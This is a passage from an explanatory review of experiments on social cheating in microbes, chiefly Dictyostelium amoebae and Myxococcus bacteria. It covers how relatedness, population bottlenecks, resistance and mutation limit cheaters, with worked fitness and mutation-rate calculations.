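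Gilbert and colleagues also worked out what such figures mean for any cheater that avoids the stalk. Let *f* be the fraction of the cheater's cells that end up in fruiting bodies made only of their own clone, and *k* the fraction of normal spore production that the cheater loses there. A normal cell has a 75% chance of becoming a spore. A cheater in a chimera always becomes one. Compared with a normal cell, a rare cheater's success is

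*w* = [0.75*f*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *f*)] / 0.75

and it spreads only if *w* is greater than 1.

If a cheater makes no spores when alone (*k* = 1) and 92% of the population's fruiting bodies are clonal (*f* = 0.92), the first term is zero and *w* is 0.08/0.75, or about 0.11. The cheater leaves about a ninth as many spores as a normal cell and soon disappears. To break even, it would have to spend three-quarters of its time in chimeras.

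Setting *w* to 1 gives the largest cost a cheater can bear and still spread, *k* = (1 − *f*)/(3*f*). This is about 3% if 92% of fruiting bodies are clonal and 10% if 77% are. Gilbert and colleagues put the upper limit at 16.6%, which implies that about two-thirds of fruiting bodies are clonal, roughly the lowest share consistent with their samples. The formula favors the cheater because it assumes that the cheater never enters the stalk of a chimera and that chimeras produce as many spores as other fruiting bodies.

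However, high relatedness does not stop a cheater whose mutation carries no fitness penalty. With *k* = 0 and *f* = 0.92, *w* is about 1.03, so the cheater gains about 3% in each round of fruiting. Santorelli and colleagues accept that relatedness cannot explain why mutants like *chtB* have not taken over in nature.

The DNA markers show whether unrelated clones have mixed, but they don't reveal a single new mutation in a cheating gene within a clone. The formula therefore applies to a cheater lineage once it has dispersed and founded its own patches, but not to the fruiting body where the mutant first appears and still has cooperators to exploit.

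Gilbert and colleagues also looked for cheaters directly, by growing 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies into separate colonies. Every colony developed normally. Earlier surveys might have missed obligate cheaters, because a researcher who finds a colony without proper fruiting bodies may not recognize it as *Dictyostelium*. Starting from spores avoids this problem. Nobody has ever found an obligate cheater in a wild population of the species, according to *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* (Medina and colleagues, 2024).

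If the 3,316 spores had been independent samples, finding no obligate cheaters among them would rule out, with 95% confidence, a frequency above about 900 per million. But many came from the same fruiting body, so they were not independent and the real upper limit is higher. The illustrative balance between mutation and selection in a pure clone gave 25 cheaters per million, which a sample of this size would almost certainly miss. The survey is good evidence that obligate cheaters are not spreading in this population, but it is compatible with mutation steadily producing a few new ones. It could not have detected facultative cheaters, because they develop normally when grown alone.

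### Cheaters among bacteria

The first known cheaters in *Myxococcus* came from an experiment described in *MyxoEE-1*, an account by Gregory Velicer's laboratory. Twelve populations, all recently descended from one cell, grew for 1,000 generations in shaken, nutrient-rich broth. Each day, the experimenters moved 1% of every population to fresh broth. The experiment did not involve starvation, so the cells never had to build a fruiting body, and the populations gradually lost their ability to glide, gather and make spores.

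Velicer and two co-workers then mixed some of the resulting strains with their ancestor and starved them together. They did the same with mutants that had defects in known developmental genes. Strains from several of the broth populations, and two of the mutants with known defects, made up a larger share of the spores than of the starting cells. The broth-grown strains could not have exploited other cells' fruiting bodies while they evolved. They had lost an ability they did not need in broth, and this happened to make them cheaters when they were mixed with a strain that still had it.

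In an experiment in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* (2022), a cheater that made up 1% of the cells produced about 25% of the spores. Each cheater cell was therefore about 33 times as likely as a cooperator to become a spore, or 1.5 on the logarithmic scale that Schaal and colleagues use. By comparison, an amoeba that avoids the stalk raises its chance of becoming a spore by a third at most. A cell's chance of becoming a spore can't exceed 100%, so no more than about 3% of the cooperators in that mixture became spores, unless the cheaters were still dividing.

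Such a large advantage does not last as the cheaters spread. *MyxoEE-1* reports that cheaters that beat cooperators while rare lose to them above a certain frequency. The *fbxA*⁻ amoebae, by contrast, were still winning when they made up three-quarters of the mixture. The difference may arise because many of the bacterial cheaters fail to make the signals that cells need to develop, and rely on signals from cooperators. As these cheaters become more common, less signal is available to each.

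Fiegna and Velicer followed this process over several generations of fruiting bodies in 2001 and 2002. *MyxoEE-2*, another account by Velicer's laboratory, explains that they mixed each of three cheaters with the same cooperator, at 1% cheaters to 99% cooperators. Each mixture then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. In a well-mixed flask, cheaters and cooperators meet at random, so high relatedness could not protect the cooperators.

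The three cheaters had different fates even though they began at the same frequency with the same partner. In some mixtures the two strains coexisted, with cheaters gaining when rare and losing when common. In others, the cheaters became so common that the population crashed at the next starvation, leaving very few survivors. A crash could eliminate the cheaters while some cooperators survived, because a few cooperators can found a new population that makes spores, whereas cheaters need cooperators to make the signals for them. Jahan and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that cheaters can also drive a whole population to extinction. In one mixture, a cheater mutated into a new kind of cooperator that the original cheater could not exploit.

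Cheaters of the same species, under the same conditions, can therefore either coexist with their parent strain or cause the population to collapse. Coexistence keeps cooperation going but does not remove the cheaters, so it is a weaker form of control than the one Gilbert and colleagues found in wild amoebae. For coexistence to occur, the cheaters must also lose their advantage before the population becomes too small to recover.

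### Costs that fall on the cheater

Some mutants fail at cheating because the broken gene also has another function. An amoeba without a working *dimA* gene doesn't respond to a signal that causes cells to become stalk, which should make it a very successful cheater. But losing the gene also causes a defect late in development, and many of the cells that start to become spores fail to finish. Gilbert and colleagues describe the mutant as a net loser at any relatedness. Losing *csaA*, a gene that affects how well cells stick together, also has harmful side effects that may keep cheaters from spreading.

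Side effects of this kind harm the *dimA* mutant even among cooperators, whereas *fbxA*⁻ does badly mainly when it has no cooperators to exploit. If most cheating mutations were like *dimA*, a clone would need no other protection against cheaters, but the *chtB* and *chtC* mutants show that some are not.

Medina and colleagues (2024) examined a harmful effect of cheating that appears only outside the laboratory. They used a wild strain of amoeba and an obligate cheater that had evolved from it in an earlier experiment, without genetic engineering. They mixed the two in proportions from 0 to 100% cheaters, let the mixtures form fruiting bodies, and measured the stalks. Every additional 10 percentage points of cheaters shortened the stalk by about 0.13 millimetres. Their fitted line gives a stalk length of 1.6 millimetres for a fruiting body without cheaters and about 0.9 millimetres for one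 that began with 50% cheaters.

Medina and colleagues infer from the steady decline that this cheater keeps its own cells out of the stalk and leaves its partner's behaviour unchanged. A normal fruiting body needs about 20% of its cells for the stalk. If the cheaters could force cooperators into the stalk, there would be enough cooperators to build a full-length one until cheaters made up about 80% of the cells. Instead, stalks became shorter as soon as the proportion of cheaters began to rise.

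A shorter stalk probably makes a passing insect or mite less likely to pick up the spores, though Medina and colleagues did not test this. The experiments with fruit flies compared only intact fruiting bodies with flattened ones. The cheater evolved in a laboratory where people carried the spores to new plates, so short stalks were not a disadvantage there.

Short stalks work against cheaters only to the extent that cheaters are more concentrated in some fruiting bodies than in others, because a short stalk harms the cooperators in a fruiting body as much as the cheaters. If every fruiting body had the same proportion of cheaters, all would have equally short stalks, and the cheaters would keep their advantage. Medina and colleagues can therefore be only partly right in suggesting that this harm could hold cheaters back even when relatedness is low. It should lower the relatedness at which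 cooperation is safe, but relatedness would still matter.

### What the cells ate before

In their work on food, Schaal and colleagues used two of the cheaters that had evolved in broth. They grew each cheater and a cooperator separately for four days, in either rich broth or broth with a tenth as much protein. They then mixed one cheater cell for every nine cooperators, to imitate a new mutant invading a population, and starved the mixture for five days.

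| Cheater's earlier food | Cooperator's earlier food | First cheater | Second cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | Cheats | Cheats |
| Poor | Rich | Cheats | Cheats, but gains less |
| Rich | Poor | No clear advantage | Cheats |
| Poor | Poor | No clear advantage | No clear advantage |

For the first cheater, only the cooperator's diet mattered. The second lost its advantage only if both strains had eaten poorly. When each strain developed alone, its earlier diet had no detectable effect on the number of spores it made, so diet must have changed how the strains affected each other. Schaal and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. For instance, underfed cooperators may release less of the signal that cheaters exploit, or underfed cheaters may respond to it more slowly. They ran each combination only four times, so they could have missed a small advantage in the cases where they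 found no clear one.

Wild strains that all make plenty of spores on their own showed something similar. A strain from California exploited one from India when both had eaten well, but not when both had eaten poorly.

Wild *Myxococcus* hunts many kinds of prey, some much harder to kill and digest than others, and often starves after feeding poorly. Laboratory tests that start with well-fed cells may therefore exaggerate how common cheating is in soil. In *Pseudomonas*, by contrast, an earlier experiment found that richer food helped cooperators against cheaters. Those cells had the food while they were cooperating, whereas the *Myxococcus* cells had eaten theirs beforehand.

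### From laboratory mutants to wild ones

A mutant that cheats on its parent strain shows that one genetic change can be enough to produce a cheater, but it is much harder to say how the same mutant would fare in the wild. Santorelli and colleagues found no disadvantage to losing *chtB*, but they argue that there must be one, since otherwise the gene would have disappeared from wild amoebae. The disadvantage may depend on temperature, acidity or moisture, or it may be too small to measure. The mutant and its parent differed by more than 11 percentage points in the share of cells that became spores, and even that difference was not statistically significant. A disadvantage of one or two per cent would not have been detected, but in nature it could be enough to eliminate a cheater over many generations.

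A mutant's success at cheating also depends on which strain it is mixed with. Experimenters usually mix a mutant with its own parent because the comparison is clean, but a mutant that disperses may meet other strains. Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance and limits effects of a defector mutation*, mixed a range of cooperators with a *Myxococcus* cheater that has a broken signalling gene, *csgA*. The cheater could exploit a close relative but none of the wild strains they tried, so the cells most at risk from a cheater of this kind are its own clone-mates. Wild strains often harm each other when they mix, whether or not one of them is a cheater, and this harm outweighed anything the mutant might have gained.

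The starting ratio is also artificial, because a new cheater begins as a single cell, while even a mixture with 1% cheaters contains many thousands of them. If a mutant's advantage is greatest when it is rare, a test in equal numbers will understate how fast it spreads at first. But a mixture that starts with thousands of mutants leaves out the risk that a single mutant cell can die by accident before its advantage matters.

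These experiments also cannot show how often cheaters arise. The genome-wide search measured how many genes can produce a cheater when inserted DNA disables them, but natural mutations usually make smaller changes, and many leave the gene working. To estimate the rate, experimenters have to start with a pure clone and wait for it to produce cheaters.

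## New cheaters evolved from a single clone

*High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity* (Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments that each began with a single *Dictyostelium* cell. In one, about a million spores founded every new generation, and cheaters evolved in most of the populations. In the other, one cell founded each new colony, and no population lost the ability to build fruiting bodies.

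### A million founders

For the experiment with a million founders, the team let an amoeba multiply until its descendants ran out of bacteria and fruited. They collected the spores, spread about a million of them over a fresh plate, and repeated this for 31 rounds in 24 separate lines. Levin, Brock and colleagues (2015), who later worked with four of these lines, explain in *Concurrent coevolution of intra-organismal cheaters and resisters* that the procedure kept any new cheater well mixed among its victims. Relatedness at the mutated gene was therefore close to 0, although every cell descended from the same ancestor.

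After the last round, the researchers thawed the ancestor, mixed it in equal numbers with each evolved line and starved each mixture. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011) reports that the descendants cheated in nearly all cases. Strassmann and Queller, two of the experimenters, write in *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae* that the cheating was statistically significant in 18 of the 24 lines. The other six may have cheated too weakly for the test to detect, or not at all.

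The team also grew clones from the evolved lines separately, and about a third could not form fruiting bodies. These clones multiplied while they had food, but gathered and died when they starved. Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues mixed four of them, one at a time, with the ancestor, and three were cheaters. Levin and colleagues later found that larger collections of non-fruiting clones also cheated the ancestor.

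In at least four lines, non-fruiters had reached half of the population or more. According to ScienceBlog's *Cheating cells are destined to fail*, spore production dropped drastically once non-fruiters outnumbered the cells that could still fruit. These lines had come close to destroying the cooperation they depended on, even though they had started from one cell and had no contact with a foreign strain.

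### Ninety lines with one founder

To find out how often mutation produces a non-fruiter, Hall, Fox and colleagues (2013) had to keep natural selection from favouring or removing such mutants. For *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits*, they started 90 lines from one cell of a laboratory strain. Every 48 hours, they picked a colony at random from each line and used a single cell to start the next colony. They did this 70 times, with about 14.2 cell generations between transfers, so each line went through about 994 generations.

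The cells were always transferred before they starved, so a mutant that could not fruit was at no disadvantage, but it also had no fruiting bodies to exploit. At the end, all 90 lines could still fruit.

A colony could grow to some 19,000 cells between transfers, but a mutation disappeared if the cell it occurred in left no descendant in the next colony. The estimate therefore counts only the direct ancestors of the surviving cells, one per line in each generation. The experiment had 90 lines and ran for 994 generations, which gave 89,460 opportunities to see a permanent loss of fruiting.

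If a cell loses the ability with probability *u* per generation, the chance of seeing no loss at all is

(1 − *u*)<sup>89,460</sup>

| True rate of loss per generation | Chance that all 90 lines keep fruiting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

By the usual 95% standard, a rate is implausible if it would have given this result less than 5% of the time. With no events in *N* trials, the upper limit is close to 3/*N*, which here is about 1 in 30,000. The true rate could be much lower, since the experiment can't distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion.

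Even the upper limit is too low for mutation alone to explain the share of non-fruiters in the lines with a million founders. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017), in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, count about 12 cell generations per round in a similar experiment. At that pace, 31 rounds come to about 370 generations, and mutation alone would have turned at most 1.2% of the cells into non-fruiters. The actual share was about a third, more than 25 times as high, so selection must have multiplied the mutants after they arose. Walker and colleagues found that changes in the same receptor, GrlG, evolved in parallel in amoebae that lost fruiting under low relatedness, which is another sign of selection.

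The limit applies only to the loss of fruiting. ScienceBlog reports that all 90 lines could fruit alone, but some cheated when mixed with their ancestor. Less drastic mutations are also far more frequent. Hall and colleagues scored the lines for eight traits, including how well they competed with the ancestor for places among the spores. For most of these traits, they estimate at least 0.0019 mutations per genome per generation, nearly 60 times the upper limit for loss of fruiting. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that facultative cheaters are rare.

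### A colony the size of a whale

Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues then calculated how large a clone could grow before non-fruiters became a problem. They imagined a single amoeba dividing until its colony had as many cells as a fruit fly, a human, an elephant or a blue whale, after which one cell would found the next colony. Non-fruiters would not become a problem even in the whale-sized colony, which takes about 60 rounds of division. Washington University in St. Louis says a clone could safely go through 100 or more.

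The upper limit on the mutation rate allows a rough check of this. Each round of division adds at most one new non-fruiter per 30,000 cells. If non-fruiters divide as fast as other cells, they would make up at most about 0.2% of the colony after 60 rounds. If one cell founded each new colony, at most about one colony in 500 would consist of non-fruiters and fail.

ScienceBlog gives a much lower figure for the whale-sized colony, 0.003%. That is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of one in 30,000, which already amounts to 0.003% after a single division. A proportion of 0.003, or 0.3%, would fit better, especially if the calculation allowed for the extra spores that mutants gain by cheating. The announcement may therefore have written the proportion as a percentage by mistake. Either figure would be too small to threaten the colony.

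The whale comparison is only about the number of cells. A real whale has many kinds of cells, and its body can fail in ways that a heap of amoebae can't. The rough check also assumes that non-fruiters have no advantage while the colony is growing, which isn't true of every cheater.

### The same fungus with and without fusion

The two amoeba experiments differed in fruiting as well as relatedness. The lines with a million founders had to fruit in every round, and the lines with one founder never did. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, point out that nobody had compared high and low relatedness under otherwise identical conditions. They made that comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*.

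*Neurospora* grows as a network of branching filaments. Filaments from different spores can fuse when they meet, and nuclei then move between them. The nuclei are therefore the units that cooperate or cheat. They share the filaments and compete to get into the next spores.

Bastiaans and colleagues started eight lines from a single spore of a strain that can fuse and eight from a single spore of a mutant that can't. Twice a week, they collected the spores from each culture and spread 1% of them, about two million, over fresh growth medium. Spores of the fusing strain fused into one large colony, in which any nucleus could benefit from what the others contributed. Spores of the mutant grew into separate colonies, so a nucleus that contributed little couldn't benefit from the nuclei in other colonies.

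The spores were single cells in both treatments, so every line passed through a single-cell stage at each transfer. This gave the fusing lines no lasting protection, because the descendants of different spores mixed again soon after germination. A single-cell stage protects cooperation only if that cell's descendants then stay together.

After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, the lines that couldn't fuse still produced as many spores as their ancestor. Spore production had fallen in all eight lines that could fuse, on average to a third of the original level. Each of these eight lines now contained at least one type that made far fewer spores when alone and at least one that still made about as many as the ancestor.

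Bastiaans and colleagues mixed each type with the ancestor at a ratio of one spore to nine. With three exceptions, the types that did badly alone did better than the ancestor in the mixture. They gained mainly by reducing the ancestor's output, and hardly at all by making more spores themselves. In crosses with the original strain, the difference was inherited as expected for a mutation in a single gene.

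The comparison was still imperfect, because the two treatments used different strains, and the mutation that prevents fusion might affect other traits. Bastiaans and colleagues therefore tested two of the cheaters against a version of the ancestor with which they could not fuse. The cheaters lost their advantage, which supports the view that fusion mattered most. But they did not fall behind either, even though one of them made only about a 64th as many spores as the ancestor when alone, and the other about a seventh. They must still have benefited from their neighbours, perhaps by using digestive enzymes that the ancestor released, or the contents of cells that died where incompatible filaments touched.

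Something similar may have happened in the lines that couldn't fuse. Types with low spore production appeared in three of the eight lines, and their shares of the spores rose from 4%, 12% and 48% after 31 transfers to 10%, 28% and 53% after 41. The evidence that these types produced fewer spores is weaker than for the fusing lines, and Bastiaans and colleagues did not test whether these types cheated. Still, the increases suggest that preventing fusion did not remove every opportunity to cheat.

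Despite low relatedness, cheaters completely replaced the other type in only one of the eight fusing lines during the same ten extra transfers. They became less common in six lines and more common in the other. The cheater that took over had an advantage at every frequency tested, while one that remained in the minority had an advantage only when it was rare.

### Cheaters that also grow faster

Bastiaans and colleagues changed whether neighbours could fuse, while Inglis and colleagues varied how amoebae spread across a plate and how they reached the next one. Inglis's team treated each plate as a simple organism and the cells on it as its body.

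To get a cheater, the researchers first put 12 lines of a wild amoeba through 15 rounds with a million founders each, then isolated nine clones that could not fruit. They mixed each clone with the ancestor, at one clone cell to nine ancestor cells, and only two clones took more than their share of the spores, so being unable to fruit does not by itself make a clone a cheater. The other seven may have spread because they grew faster, or they may have been recent mutants that had not spread.

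Inglis and colleagues mixed the clone that gained most with its ancestor, at 1% cheaters to 99% cooperators. On half the plates, they put a drop of the mixture in the centre, so the cells had to grow outwards and relatives tended to stay together. On the other half, they spread the cells evenly. After a week, they took 16 fruiting bodies from each plate, either all from one spot or from 16 spots around a circle, and used their spores to start the next plate. They ran six plates for each of the four combinations through five rounds of growth.

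| How the cells grew | Where the spores came from | Expected relatedness | What happened to the cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outwards from the centre | One spot | High | Did not spread |
| Evenly over the plate | One spot | Intermediate | Did not spread |
| Evenly over the plate | 16 spots | Low | Increased on four of six plates |
| Outwards from the centre | 16 spots | Intermediate | Increased on all six plates, and by the most |

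The cheater did best when the cells grew outwards from the centre and the spores came from all over the plate. If relatedness were all that mattered, it should have done best when growth and dispersal both mixed the cells.

In further tests, the cheater also divided faster than its ancestor. When cells start in the centre, they go through more generations before they fill the plate, so a fast-growing mutant has more time to increase its share of the population. It also reaches fresh food first and leaves less of it for the cells behind. In a mixture that started in the centre with 10% cheaters, cheaters were much more common at the edge of the plate than in the middle.

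Faster growth only partly explains the surprise, because the cheater had the same head start on the plates where the spores came from one spot but failed to spread there. Inglis and colleagues suggest that areas full of cheaters may have had too few fruiting bodies, so someone looking for 16 in one place had to move towards the cooperators. The chosen spots may also have missed the cheaters because there were so few at the start. Six plates are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

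A cell can grow fast without exploiting others, so fast growth alone is not cheating. This mutant both grew fast and cheated, because its extra descendants still needed other cells to build a stalk. Inglis and colleagues don't know whether one mutation caused both traits. They expect the combination to be common, because cells that stop making something for the group can use the energy they save to divide, although the *fbxA*⁻ mutant has no growth advantage.

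A growth advantage is especially dangerous in a large body because it applies at every division, whereas a cheater that avoids the stalk gains only once per life cycle. Suppose the non-fruiters in the whale-sized colony divided 10% faster than the other cells and arose at the highest rate consistent with the 90 lines. They would then make up about 3% of the colony after 60 divisions, compared with 0.2% without the growth advantage, and about a third after 100 divisions. Founding the next colony from one cell would still separate them from the cells they exploit, but colonies would fail much more often. The reassuring result for large clones therefore depends on mutants not growing faster than the cells around them.

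### How narrow a bottleneck has to be

Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, whose cells cooperate by sticking together in a layer called a biofilm. Every four days, a disturbance reduced each population to a set size. The six sizes tested ranged from 1,000 to 100 million cells. The more cells survived, the more common cheaters became.

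Lineages can also mix when cells move between established groups. In a doctoral thesis, Freund (2023) compared *Myxococcus* populations that had evolved with little migration between groups to populations that had evolved with regular mixing. Groups from the low-migration populations performed better, which Freund attributes to less conflict within them.

The 2026 experiment by Kalathera and colleagues, which founded each new round with either 1% or 15% of the *Myxococcus* cells, agrees with these results on fruiting. Clones from the 15% lines varied widely in how many spores they made, and some exploited others. When the researchers mixed a poor spore-maker from one of these lines with a good one, the poor one made about 25 times as many spores as it did alone, and the good one made about one-fortieth as many. A change to a single DNA letter contributed greatly to this. When the researchers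 put the mutation into the ancestor, the resulting mutant made far fewer spores alone but did better when mixed with the original ancestor. Clones from the 1% lines gained no such benefit from the ancestor.

Kalathera and colleagues also measured growth in broth, which is partly cooperative because the cells share the enzymes that digest protein. Here too the tight bottleneck produced better results, with the 1% clones growing about three times as much as the 15% clones in 48 hours. But the wide bottleneck produced better germination and hunting. In a test of one clone from each treatment, nearly all the 15% clone's spores germinated within four hours, compared with almost none of the 1% clone's. Clones from the 15% lines mostly hunted as well as the ancestor or better. Over two full life cycles in competition with the ancestor, they left about a thousand times as many descendants as it did,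 while the 1% clones left about the same number as the ancestor.

A trade-off between making spores and germinating may explain why no line kept every trait. Among 13 wild strains, those that made more spores tended to germinate less well. If mutations that improve one of these traits usually harm the other, no bottleneck can preserve both, and experiments that measure only fruiting will overstate how much a bottleneck protects cooperation.

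The 1% bottleneck is also unlikely to have worked by raising relatedness. Even this bottleneck let about 100,000 cells through, so relatedness, calculated as one divided by the number of founders, was practically 0 in both treatments. In Kalathera and colleagues' computer model, the size of the bottleneck did not affect the outcome, which depended on how much fitness cells lost by making spores and how freely germinating cells shared what they released. The tighter bottleneck may instead have removed more new mutants by chance before they could become common. This might also have happened in Brockhurst's populations, since a bottleneck of 1,000 cells usually excludes a mutant that makes up only one cell in a million.

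The *Myxococcus* result therefore supports the amoeba and fungus experiments on fruiting but limits what one can conclude from them. A bottleneck of many thousands of cells can slow the rise of some cheaters, but it doesn't give a population the common interest that a single founder does.

### Differences that cheating does not explain

An earlier experiment with *Dictyostelium* also found different outcomes at high and low relatedness, but cheating did not explain the difference. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild clones and maintained twelve populations under each condition. After ten rounds of fruiting, every population showed the same pattern, with one clone prevailing at high relatedness and three predominating at low relatedness.

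The experimenters had expected low relatedness to help social cheaters persist, but they concluded that exploitation did not explain why two additional clones survived at low relatedness. Chance is not a good explanation either, because all twelve populations in each treatment gave the same result. Clones also compete while they feed and divide, and a change in neighbours can affect more than their chances of becoming spores.

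This result is consistent with the evidence that cheaters evolve from a single clone. Saxer and colleagues began with eight established wild strains. In nature, fruiting bodies mostly consist of close relatives, and selection has had a long time to remove obligate cheaters. Their experiment also lasted ten rounds, compared with 31 for Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues, so new mutants had much less time to spread. It mainly tested which existing strains would win, which a strain can do without cheating.

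It does mean that a difference between high and low relatedness is not by itself evidence of cheating.

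## How descendants of one clone resist, recover or become incompatible

None of the 24 amoeba lines that restarted from a million spores each round died out, although non-fruiters made up at least half of some lines by the end. Levin and colleagues wondered whether the cells that could still fruit had also evolved and become harder to exploit.

### Resistance in amoebae

The team took four of the lines in which non-fruiters had become this common. From each, they pooled 25 non-fruiting clones and, separately, 25 fruiting clones. They mixed one part non-fruiters with three parts of either the ancestor or the fruiters from the same line. If the fruiters had not changed, non-fruiters should have made up the same share of the spores in both mixtures.

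They then repeated the test with single clones from the three lines in which resistance had looked clearest. This time the non-fruiters made up three-quarters of each mixture.

| Non-fruiters mixed with | Non-fruiters' share of the cells | Their share of the spores |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor (pooled clones) | 25% | 66% |
| Fruiters from the same line (pooled clones) | 25% | 34% |
| Ancestor (single clones) | 75% | 92% |
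| Fruiters from the same line (single clones) | 75% | 68% |

In both tests, the non-fruiters' share rose greatly against the ancestor but did not change significantly against fruiters from their own line. The lines all descended from one cell, so both the cheating and the resistance to it must have arisen by mutation within 31 rounds of fruiting.

Individual clones varied widely around the averages. In the 12 pairings of single clones from the same line, the non-fruiter gained in four, broke even in two and lost in six. Some fruiters were therefore still easy to exploit, while others took more than their share of the spores. Biologists call resistance "noble" if it only stops a cheater from gaining, and "ignoble" if the resister gains at the cheater's expense.

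Levin and colleagues think it unlikely that the fruiters simply became better at living in the laboratory, because the strain comes from amoebae collected in 1933 and had already had more than 75 years to adapt. The non-fruiters had also spent just as long in the experiment, so this explanation would require them to have adapted more slowly than the fruiters. But nobody competed the evolved fruiters directly against the ancestor, so a general improvement may have contributed.

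Alternatively, the fruiters may have started to separate from the non-fruiters before building anything, leaving the non-fruiters to fail by themselves. The researchers saw no failed fruiting bodies in the mixtures. They don't know how the resistance works.

Two earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one, amoebae evolved resistance after four rounds with a cheater that the experimenters kept from evolving. In the other, cooperators evolved resistance only when the cheaters could not evolve. But that experiment lasted just ten generations, which may have been too short for cooperators to catch up with evolving cheaters.

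Resistance may explain why all 24 lines survived, but Levin and colleagues cannot rule out that some would have died out later. They suggest that resistance and modest relatedness might together prevent extinction even if neither could alone. This is plausible because the less a cheater gains within each group, the less it can harm the group and still spread.

### Selfish policing in bacteria

Pauline Manhes and Gregory Velicer tested *Myxococcus* cooperators against a cheater that could not evolve. *MyxoEE-5*, an account by Velicer's laboratory, describes four populations that went through 20 cycles of starvation and growth in broth alongside the cheater. Only the cooperators were resistant to an antibiotic, so the experimenters could kill the cheaters during each growth phase and add fresh ones from the original stock before the next starvation.

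At first the cheater made more than its share of the spores by using a signal that only the cooperators produced, but by the end the cooperators were winning. Manhes and Velicer mixed the evolved cooperators with their ancestor, with and without the cheater. According to Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011), most of the evolved populations strongly outcompeted the ancestor only when the cheater was present. They had adapted mainly to the cheater and much less to starvation in general.

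The ancestor also benefited, making far more spores in a mixture of all three strains than with the cheater alone. Manhes and Velicer nevertheless call the policing selfish, because the cells that suppress the cheater gain from doing so and sacrifice nothing for the others.

Policing that lowers a cell's own fitness creates a second opportunity to cheat, because a neighbour can leave the job to others and still benefit. It therefore needs high relatedness or some other support to spread. Selfish policing, which benefits the cell that does it, can spread without such support, even in a thoroughly mixed population. In many insect colonies, by contrast, workers suppress one another's reproduction for the benefit of relatives.

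Selfish policing also doesn't guarantee a more cooperative population. *MyxoEE-5* reports that the populations that had evolved resistance to the cheater made fewer spores than before when it was absent, and that they could cheat on their own ancestor. Infection Control Today adds that some could exploit both the ancestor and the original cheater. If the evolved populations had spread among their ancestors, total spore production might well have fallen.

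The suppression was more specific than a general attack on competitors, but it also worked against other cheaters that the populations had never encountered. Nobody knows the mechanism. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a review of cooperation in *Myxococcus*, mentions the common belief that the evolved cells release a substance that inhibits the cheater. It compares this to *Pseudomonas*, whose cooperators supposedly poison cheaters with cyanide.

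That parallel is doubtful. In *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (2019), Smith, Cozart and colleagues grew *Pseudomonas* cheaters alongside cooperators that made cyanide and cooperators that didn't. The cheaters grew equally well with both, and they withstood added cyanide as well as normal cells did. So a cheater's failure in a mixture doesn't by itself show that its neighbours are attacking it.

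### A cheater that became a cooperator

Cooperation can also return through a mutation in the cheater. In the experiment with three cheaters in Velicer's laboratory, one cheater drove its population into a crash and then mutated into a new kind of cooperator. The researchers named the new strain Phoenix, or PX. It made more surviving cells than either of the original strains, according to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*. *MyxoEE-2* reports that PX displaced the original cooperator.

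Velicer, Raddatz and colleagues (2006), in *Comprehensive mutation identification in an evolved bacterial cooperator and its cheating ancestor*, sequenced the strain's 9.14 million DNA letters. PX differed from its original laboratory ancestor by 15 single-letter mutations, and they found no duplicated or rearranged stretches of DNA. Fourteen of the mutations had appeared while the lineage was evolving from a cooperator into a cheater in rich broth, and the fifteenth restored fruiting.

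This last mutation changed a C to an A in the gene for a small RNA called Pxr. Chen, Velicer and Yu (2017), in *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, explain that Pxr normally stops cells from building fruiting bodies while they have food. When food runs out, the active form of Pxr quickly becomes scarce, and development can begin. In the cheater, the active form remained plentiful during starvation and continued to block development. PX still produces Pxr, but the changed letter lies in a loop of the RNA and stops it from blocking development. The cheater also made large numbers of spores when researchers deleted the whole gene from it.

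The lineage thus regained cooperation without undoing any of the 14 earlier mutations. Many different mutations can disable a gene, but only one can restore a particular DNA letter. If a cheater fails to cooperate because a gene keeps blocking cooperation, a second mutation that disables that gene may therefore be a much more likely route to recovery than reversing the original mutation. A cheater with a different kind of defect might not recover so easily.

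The recovery also depended on the cooperators, which kept the cheater's lineage alive through repeated starvation until the necessary mutation occurred. *MyxoEE-2* describes the original cooperator as having made the recovery possible, although PX then replaced that cooperator.

Losing Pxr may be harmful outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues note that if the normal strain lacks the gene, it can start to develop while food is still plentiful. Cells that stop growing to make spores too soon would waste food, but this might hardly matter in an experiment that alternates rich broth with complete starvation.

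The change in timing may also help explain why PX's cheating parent could not exploit it. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports that other strains without working Pxr suppress a different cheater that has a large advantage among normal cells. So do strains with a mutation in *rpoB*, which encodes part of the machinery that reads genes. That mutation also lets cells develop while they still have food. Resistance to cheating can therefore come with a change in when cells develop, and need not evolve specifically to counter cheaters.

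### Lines that evolved apart

The *Myxococcus* lines that became incompatible with one another came from an experiment that Olaya Rendueles and colleagues published in 2015. Two colonies of the same clone usually grow towards each other on a plate and merge. The team tested whether colonies would still merge after their lineages had evolved separately. The lines had spread across agar plates for many two-week cycles. At the end of each cycle, the team moved a small piece from the edge of each colony to the centre of a fresh plate, without mixing the lines.

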